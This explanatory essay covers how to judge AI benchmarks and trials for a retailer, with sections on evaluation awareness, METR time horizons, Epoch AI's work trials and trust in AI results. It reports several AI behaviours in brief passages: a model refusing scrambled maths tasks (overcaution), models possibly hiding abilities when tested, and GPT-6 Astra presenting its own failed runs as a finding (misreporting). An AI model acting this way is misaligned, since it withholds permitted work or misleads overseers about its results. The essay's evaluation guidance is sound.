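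Changing a detail that should alter the answer tests whether the system uses that detail. In another of Apple's questions, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes reduces the total to $24. A model that still answers $31 is probably reciting a solution or ignoring part of the question, so it probably answered the original correctly without having the ability being tested. A different wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the extra rate also makes the problem harder. All the models in the study did worse as clauses like this accumulated, as many people would.

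### Asking for the same ability in another form

A person who can define a haiku correctly can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that exams can rely on this because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand in other ways, the same questions reveal much less. A model may then answer them correctly without understanding the concept, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

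Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including the sunk cost fallacy. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples and edit existing ones. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at writing examples and 40% at editing them. It also misclassified about 27% of examples, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

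The claim that no human would show this pattern is too strong. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't construct a game that has one. The models are also old, though DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among them, did no better overall than the rest. The method is useful whether or not the theory holds. The managers could ask a system to define the sunk cost fallacy, spot it in an email, and decide whether to finish an expensive shop display. If the system defines the fallacy correctly but would finish a display that loses money, its correct definition doesn't show that it can avoid the fallacy. If it makes the right decision but defines the fallacy badly, testing only the definition would underestimate its ability.

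The number of answer options can change a score. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 got 90.0% of a set of medical cases right when there was one wrong option and 78.5% when there were three. Lucky guesses explain less than half of the drop, since a model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would fall only from 90% to 85%. The rest of the drop probably comes from cases where the model could rule out a single wrong option without knowing the right answer.

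### Changing the conditions and reading the answers

*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools, time and effort to bring out a system's best performance. It can matter more than the choice of model. On the puzzles without irrelevant rules, GPT-5.4 scored 30 points higher with high reasoning effort than with none, so a tester who left reasoning off would have seriously underestimated it. If a better prompt or more time raises the score, the system already had the ability when it failed earlier. If nothing helps, the ability is probably missing, but testers can never try every prompt. The managers should also record the score under the settings they intend to pay for, since a best score from the most expensive setting won't reflect the performance the shops get.

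The last check is to read what the system wrote. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or weaving two problems together, and told the models how to undo each change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's answers showed that it had mostly refused to try, which someone reading only the scores could mistake for an inability to reason about unfamiliar text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. They also counted any answer that hit the length limit as a failure, so a model could have the ability and still fail by running out of space.

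Reading the answers can also expose bad scoring. Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* quotes Kathy McKeown, a language researcher at Columbia University, on a popular summarising test whose reference summaries contain claims that are not in the original articles. The test scores a system's summary by comparing it with the reference summaries, so it can reward the system for making things up.

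A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence of what happened than its final answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time to see whether the answer depended on it. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. Some of the unnecessary steps may be harmless repetition, since a model can still reach the answer if another sentence contains the same fact. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning relied more on their steps. Testers can use the written reasoning to find a likely cause, then change the task to check it.

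### Reviews of published benchmarks

Benchmark makers often don't do these checks themselves. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

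The missing uncertainty estimates are easy to add. The kitchenware chain's system got 184 of 200 sales questions right, or 92%, with a standard error of about 2 points. A rival that got 178 right might be just as good. It is harder to fix a test whose items were chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a competition that bans calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers. Good results on those problems are weak evidence that a system can handle a real invoice. The review itself involved a lot of judgement, and when two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

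A second approach is to see which benchmarks rank models alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measure different things, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than either does with a knowledge test, but often they did not. Some benchmarks agreed more with those that shared their format than with those that shared their subject. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A good BBQ score may therefore partly reflect a more capable model rather than a fairer one, yet BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

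The models range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, a spread so wide that almost any valid test would rank them in a similar order. This could explain the results for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge without implying a flaw in the tests. The weak agreement among safety tests with the same label is more troubling, because differences in size can't explain it.

### Tests that models recognise

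Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it ran the simulated vending machine. The International Programme on AI Evaluation's *Open Problems in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this awareness among 39 unsolved problems. Another is dissimulation, where a system hides what it can do or how it tends to behave.

When a model thinks it is being tested, its score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The model might be more careful than usual, or it might look for tricks that aren't there and do worse. Altering the items won't show which, because the altered versions are tests too. The managers can reduce the problem by using real invoices and emails, with their usual typing errors, and by leaving out anything that sounds like an exam. They can also compare scores on versions that look more and less like a test. A gap would be a warning, but no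 gap might only mean that the model recognised both as tests.

### Why the system sells pans at a loss

Suppose the managers ask their system to price 40 products and it prices 12 of them below cost. One is a pan that comes in cases of twelve. A case costs $216 plus $24 for delivery, so each pan costs $20, but the system prices it at $18.50.

There are four possible explanations for that price. The system may have made an arithmetic mistake. It may have missed the delivery charge, which is in a separate file, and used $18 as the cost of the pan, much as Claudius sold metal cubes without checking what they cost. It may have agreed too readily to a customer's request for $18.50. Or it may have misinterpreted the instruction to set "a competitive price", because the supermarket next door charges $19.

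The managers first repeat the task unchanged and again get 12 prices below cost. They then run four versions, each with a single change.

| Change | What it tests | Prices below cost, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 |
| Add a calculator | Arithmetic | 12 |
| Put delivery charges on the same page | Missing cost data | 11 |
| Remove customers' messages | Eagerness to please | 10 |
| Ask for "the most profitable price" | Misunderstood goal | 1 |

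A fall from 12 to 1 can't easily be explained by chance, unlike a difference of one or two. The system took "competitive" to mean cheaper than the supermarket. It could set profitable prices all along, so these failures were not due to a lack of ability.

If the managers had written "never sell below cost" in the last version, the losses would probably have stopped whatever their cause, and the managers would not have learned what it was. A rule like that is a sensible safeguard to add after the cause has been found.

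Testing one change at a time can also miss a combination of causes. If the system had lacked the delivery charges and misunderstood the goal, correcting only one of these problems might not have helped much. When no single change makes a difference, the managers should make all four at once and, if that works, undo them one at a time.

The vague instruction only partly excuses the system's mistake. The chain's buyers would have known that "competitive" didn't mean selling at a loss, and shop managers will keep writing vague instructions. So the managers should correct this instruction and then test the system on other ambiguous ones.

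### Mitchell's critique and the replies

Mitchell calls current methods for testing AI "at best, deeply flawed". Besides contamination and shortcuts, she objects that benchmarks usually report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether a system could handle a slightly different question. She also objects to giving machines human exams, which are designed for candidates who haven't memorised much of the internet. She thinks benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. She adds that AI researchers have generally not adopted the kind of control experiments that psychologists spend years learning to design for babies and animals.

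One reply is that some of the evidence for fragile reasoning has its own weaknesses. The strongest reasoning models of 2026 may have much less trouble with the kiwi problem, which Mitchell cites. However, Długosz and colleagues didn't examine the irrelevant clauses, so their statistical objections don't apply to this problem.

Critics may also be comparing machines with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and argues that critics have been far more sceptical about machines' scores than about the human performance they compare them with. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for instance, say that one wouldn't expect the scores of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics to vary as much as a model's when only the names in a question change. That expectation is plausible, but a fair comparison would give children the same questions.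 This objection matters less to a buyer, who can measure the people who would otherwise do the work.

Demand ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index both predicted results on tests they had not been fitted to, so the claim that benchmarks rarely predict anything is partly wrong. But these are mostly predictions from one test to another, and Fable 5.2's record on the index did not carry over even to a simulated vending business.

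Mitchell is right to distrust a benchmark score on its own, but the controls she wants already exist and often take little time. A retailer can alter 40 pricing tasks in an afternoon. Her objection about jobs is harder to answer. She argues that benchmarks test separate tasks, while most jobs require people to understand how tasks relate and to adapt when circumstances change. A system could pass every altered version of the pricing test and still set prices that sell out the pans it has just promised to another shop.

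## Running trials on real work

To find out whether its system would promise the same pans to two shops, the chain has to give it jobs that affect one another. The managers could copy one shop's records from a past fortnight and have the system handle everything in the order it arrived. Its orders and prices would go to graders instead of suppliers and customers, so mistakes would do no harm. This replay can show whether the system remembers on the second Thursday what it ordered on the first Monday, but not how customers would have reacted to different prices.

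### Setting up the trial

The managers also need a larger sample of separate jobs. If they pick the jobs themselves, they will probably pick memorable ones, so they should draw most of them at random from the chain's records. A random sample will include the dull jobs that fill most days, such as correcting an address on an order, but few rare ones. If product recalls, bankrupt suppliers and misprinted prices together make up 5% of the work, 60 random jobs will include about three of these, so the managers draw 40 ordinary jobs and 20 rare ones.

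Suppose the system does 34 of the 40 ordinary jobs acceptably (85%) and 8 of the 20 rare ones (40%) (all the chain's figures are invented). That is 42 out of 60, or 70%, but the sample contains far more rare jobs than a normal month does. Weighting each kind by how often it occurs gives 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 83%. The managers should still look at the 40% on its own, since one botched recall could do more harm than a year of wrong addresses. With only 60 jobs, the trial would also more likely than not miss a fault that occurs once in 100 jobs.

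The managers should write down the standard before anyone sees the system's work. A manager who has just read a charming letter with the wrong delivery date may decide that the date wasn't so important. For letters, they might list 20 requirements, such as the right order number and no promises that the chain can't keep, and mark which failures are serious enough to fail the whole letter.

They should then report the share of jobs that pass as well as the average number of points. Suppose one system meets all 20 points in 65 of 100 letters and none in the rest, while another meets 13 points in every letter. Both average 65%, but only the first has written any letters that the chain could send as they stand.

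The chain's buyers should do the same jobs from the same files. Somebody who isn't grading then removes the names from all the answers, puts them into one template and shuffles them. A template won't hide fluent prose, though, and in the consultants' experiment graders gave AI users' answers higher marks for coherence even when the recommendation was wrong. It would help if one person checked prices, quantities and dates against the files before another read the letters for tone. If two people grade some of the same letters separately, the managers can see how much the result depends on the grader.

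The trial should record staff time, including time spent checking. Suppose a buyer takes 12 minutes to write a letter. With the system, she spends 1 minute asking for it, 4 checking it and another 10 fixing it if it fails. If 30% of letters fail, the average is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 minutes. If 70% fail, the average is 12 minutes, so the chain saves no time and still has to pay for the system.

The record should also include any help people gave the system, because a list of successes alone would give the system credit for their work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

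If staff will work alongside the system, the trial has to test people and system together. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, piloted such a trial in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. One task can't show what the ratio would be for other work. The random assignment is still worth copying, because if the keenest staff chose the newer system, the trial would partly measure their keenness.

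### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on jobs its staff do regularly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported results in October for six models on five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They scored each piece of work by the share of points it met on a rubric they would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%.

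Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because they would have rejected or revised all of that work if a colleague had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier parts of the rubric. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

One of Astra's mistakes would have been easy to miss in a polished write-up. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, with many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, put too much into a chart, while a staff designer's version was clean and simple.

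*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Graders marked the work by hand, and no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. On the research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so the kitchenware chain has good reason not to let its system grade itself.

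The index was a better guide to the October trial. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, and the two tied in that trial. The 17-point gap in November may reflect a real difference that benchmarks miss, or it may come from one or two kinds of task. If the November trial had five equally weighted kinds, as in October, a score 85 points lower on just one would produce the whole gap.

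The employee standard is demanding, and people's first drafts often need revision too. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the result again depends on who the models are compared with. For a fair comparison, a firm would need to measure how often its own employees meet the rubric on their first attempt.

Epoch AI also removes a task once a model can do it. It dropped basic chart-making from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing these tasks keeps the trial useful for finding the next task to hand over, but an average over the remaining tasks understates how much of the job AI can do.

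### How METR measures a time horizon

Epoch AI's 65% and the kitchenware chain's 83% have no common unit. METR's unit is the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in that unit and is usually stated at a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

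*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂*h* − log₂*t*))).

*P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β for the original tasks is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e^0.6).

OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts four successes in five, was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56. Extending the same curve would give a 90% horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort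 the result. For a buyer who needs high reliability, a system already fails far too often on tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

An AI system that succeeds at 50% of tasks of a given length may still be consistent on many of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating each job a few times in a trial can show which group it belongs to. This is more useful than the average because the managers can keep using the system for jobs it always gets right and stop using it for those it always fails.

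The curve treats each tenfold increase in task length as an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

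A job's length can also be misleading, because a long job may consist of many short tasks. A buyer might take a week to price 500 products at five minutes each, but METR would call that a five-minute task done 500 times. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suspects that many month-long projects divide into smaller pieces too. If so, a system that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to keep a much longer project going, provided a person or another AI system can divide it up well.

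### Growth and uncertainty up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the older set. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, puts the doubling time in METR's earlier plot at four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

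The horizons are much less certain than their growth. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once, so the tasks could do little to distinguish it from a stronger model. METR had also guessed the human times for many of the long tasks instead of measuring them. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

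*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in METR's human times matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or too short by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Such a shift wouldn't change the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

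Models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't check this kind of work, and it may take months to learn whether some of it, such as a choice of research direction, was right.

Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of useful designs, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Models seem to be improving at judgement, but nobody has a doubling time for it, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

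Evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index that the best 80% horizon in September was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. Naam's estimate is an extrapolation from benchmark scores, not a METR measurement, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Correcting for both would narrow the gap, but only very large errors could account for all of it.

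### Separate horizons for separate fields

A single horizon averages over the tasks the testers chose, and METR chose mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In 2025, METR used nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in other fields. Horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen. A model that could manage a 100-minute programming task might therefore manage only one to two and a half minutes of clicking through a website.

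These estimates are rough and the models are old, but the differences are large enough to matter. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, but were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

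The reason for a short horizon matters too. A paper on one computer-use benchmark traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If the kitchenware chain's system fails to place orders for this reason, the chain can avoid the problem by using a supplier that accepts orders by email. A short horizon caused by bad decisions would be harder to fix.

A horizon isn't meaningful in fields where longer tasks aren't much harder for the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a video's length has little effect on how hard the questions are. Price was also a poor guide to the difficulty of freelance programming jobs, since OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive ones.

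Shopkeeping has the same problem with short tasks. A person minding a shop would see within seconds that $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks is a good offer, but Claudius didn't take it. A horizon measured on software tasks would not have predicted that failure. The managers could estimate separate horizons for analysis, letters and pricing, but they should first check that success falls as their jobs get longer. Where it doesn't, the plain success rate is easier to understand and more accurate.

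### Whose work the results describe

Benchmarks built from many occupations cover more kinds of work than METR's tasks, but their makers still have to choose the occupations. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they worked with 14 specialist data companies and chose fields where the best models would have the most impact. They criticise two other broad benchmarks, GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations.

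Their choice suits someone tracking the most advanced models, but it is less helpful to a shopkeeper because retail isn't one of the 11 fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, despite doing badly at software engineering, but finished well behind Fable 5.2 in Epoch AI's trial. Both results can be correct because the two organisations sampled different work. The GDPx fields also average only about 19 tasks each. A pass rate near 50% on 19 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a modest lead in one field could be luck.

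Ease of scoring also skews the choice of tasks. A program can check thousands of answers overnight, while a person may need an hour to judge one marketing plan, so testers on a budget fill their trials with tasks a program can check. Developers can also train on those tasks more easily. For this reason, METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. It has also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The kitchenware managers should decide how many jobs of each kind to include before they work out how to grade them, and allow most of a morning for an experienced buyer to grade a clearance plan.

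The people in the comparison can also distort the result. METR's professionals are skilled but new to each project, and METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so these times make AI look closer to an experienced employee than it is. Using only successful attempts makes AI look less capable than it is, because a task that most people fail is harder than you would guess from the times of those who succeed. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, time horizons rose by 28–47%.

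The difference could decide whether the system is worth having for the chain. Suppose a freelancer takes 60 minutes to plan an order of saucepans, and the buyer who has handled them for six years takes 15. If checking and correcting the system's plan takes 20 minutes, using the system is 40 minutes faster than having the freelancer plan the order but 5 minutes slower than having the buyer do it.

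## Grounds for trusting a particular result

A trial shows the kitchenware managers how often their system succeeds, but a buyer must decide whether to use a particular letter or price it produced. The system did about 83% of the chain's jobs acceptably. At that rate, about 17 of its next 100 jobs will be bad, and the 83% doesn't show which ones.

How much someone trusts a result can therefore differ from how much they trust the system that produced it. A buyer can reasonably accept a total from a system she thinks is bad at sums if she has added up the figures herself. She can also reject a price below cost, even from a system with an excellent record.

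### Reliance and trust

Philosophers usually mean more by trust than expecting something to work. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", whereas people who merely rely on something can only be disappointed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, an alarm clock that breaks may disappoint its owner but doesn't betray her. Baier explained the difference by saying that when we trust people, we rely on their goodwill towards us.

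Later philosophers doubted that trust should be defined by goodwill. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones at first added that we expect the person we trust to respond to the fact that we are counting on her. She later gave up the goodwill theory, partly because a definition broad enough to cover every case would mean very little. Katherine Hawley based her account on commitments instead.

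*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) summarises such views as defining trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and describes a dispute over whether AI can supply that factor. Some philosophers think AI systems have enough agency to bear commitments, while others think that people who trust an AI system really trust its designers. Another account drops the extra factor and defines trusting an AI system as relying on it without monitoring it.

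That last definition is the most useful for the chain, because its managers have to decide which results can go out unchecked. They can hold the system's seller to a contract, but an apology from the system would be worthless. Holton says that relying on something only requires planning on it, so the managers don't need certainty. Trust is usually trust in someone to do a particular thing, so "we trust the system" means little unless the managers say which job they trust it to do.

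### Checking the result itself

The best ground for accepting a result is a check that would expose a mistake whoever or whatever had made it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Nobody could have read that much in a day, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had certified it as correct. (Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean.)

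Four checks support the proof. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines. Two separate tools showed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them, and Lean itself has had such a bug. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1.5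 million declarations behind them. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

Belief in the theorem therefore doesn't depend on Claude's general competence. The proof would be just as good if the same model had always lost money running vending machines. Belief also doesn't depend on understanding the proof. On November 22, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

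A proof checker leaves one important job to people, which is making sure that the formal statement says what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*

when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, although no proof of it could pass. A slip that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous. If someone had accidentally covered only *n* = 3, a valid proof of that far easier theorem would pass every check.

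For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement for Mathlib, so people had settled what would count as success before Claude found the proof. Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Xena published its post, the author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

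Only some of the results in OpenAI's October mathematics release came with such a check. The company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Those three are 0.4% of the release, which is a minimum error rate because it counts only errors found within a day.

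Code in the folder doesn't guarantee that a computer has checked the paper's main claim, either. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result in the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A careful reader would therefore sort the papers by what the code proves and wait for specialists to read the rest. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, concedes that such proofs are hard to confirm without expert review.

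The kitchenware chain can check some results nearly as decisively, using a short program to confirm that an order adds up and that every price is above cost. But it could still repeat the Fermat mistake by assuming that any price above cost is a good one, since a $900 saucepan would also pass the check.

### A record on similar tasks

Most work in a shop can't come with a proof, so buyers rely on the system's track record. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this kind of reasoning, which they call *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a person is justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody could follow all the steps. In their example of an espresso machine, a good cup is a reason to expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

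Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, such as models of epidemics, and they list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree
- a history of successes and failures
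- expert knowledge

They consider expert knowledge weak by itself and verification and validation much stronger. Each source must itself be reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain ends. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) describes the approach as a way to answer or avoid the problem that nobody can see how such systems reach their results.

With an uneven system, it is difficult to apply the assumption that a process reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one, because somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem. In an example from *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, someone looks at a tree and judges that it is a maple. Eyesight in general is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more reliable still. Identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction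 usually fails, but this tree is behind a transparent one. The judgement is an instance of all these types of process, so its reliability depends on which type we choose.

Suppose the kitchenware chain's system prices an enamel casserole from a new supplier. It has set good prices 60 times out of 100 overall, 18 out of 20 for cookware and 1 out of 2 for products from new suppliers (invented figures). The casserole fits all three categories, but their success rates are 60%, 90% and 50%. The overall record mixes very different jobs, and the record for new suppliers has only two cases.

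The managers can narrow down the choice, though no formula settles it. Similar jobs should have similar inputs and call for a similar kind of answer, so a good record on letters to new suppliers is little evidence of how well the model will handle prices. The managers can also rate how much of each ability the two jobs require and check whether the new one requires much more of any. They shouldn't go by whether the jobs look alike to a person, since a model can fail on a question nearly identical to one it got right.

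An AI system can also have a good record for the wrong reasons. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays very accurately in tests. Its positive and negative images came from different collections, and the model had partly learned to tell the collections apart, for instance by the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Some of its answers were correct only because the collection an image came from happened to match the diagnosis.

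Vandenburgh concludes that we should trust a result only if we are in a position to *know* it is right, which requires that the model could not easily have been wrong. For example, a correct diagnosis fails this standard if it would have been wrong had the patient sat a little lower. The standard suits medicine better than shopkeeping, where a buyer who is 90% sure of a price can sensibly act on it if a mistake would cost only a few dollars.

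The test behind the standard is still useful to her. Perhaps the system priced cookware well by copying the recommended prices in those suppliers' files. If so, its 18 successes would not be evidence of how well it would price a casserole whose file has no recommended price. The managers could check by deleting the recommended prices from the old files and running the jobs again.

### The system's stated confidence

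A buyer could also ask the system how sure it is. The answer helps only if it is calibrated, which means that for every level of confidence *c*,

*P*(right | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*.

To test this, the managers ask for a confidence level with each of the 100 old pricing cases (the results are invented).

| Stated confidence | Prices | Good prices | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
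| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 17 | 57% | 13 points |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |

Weighting each gap by its share of the prices gives a *calibration error* of 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 13.3 + 0.2 × 10 = 16 points. The system is overconfident at every level, but its confidence levels are still informative, since prices marked 90% are right more often than those marked 50%. The managers can read "90%" as "about 70%".

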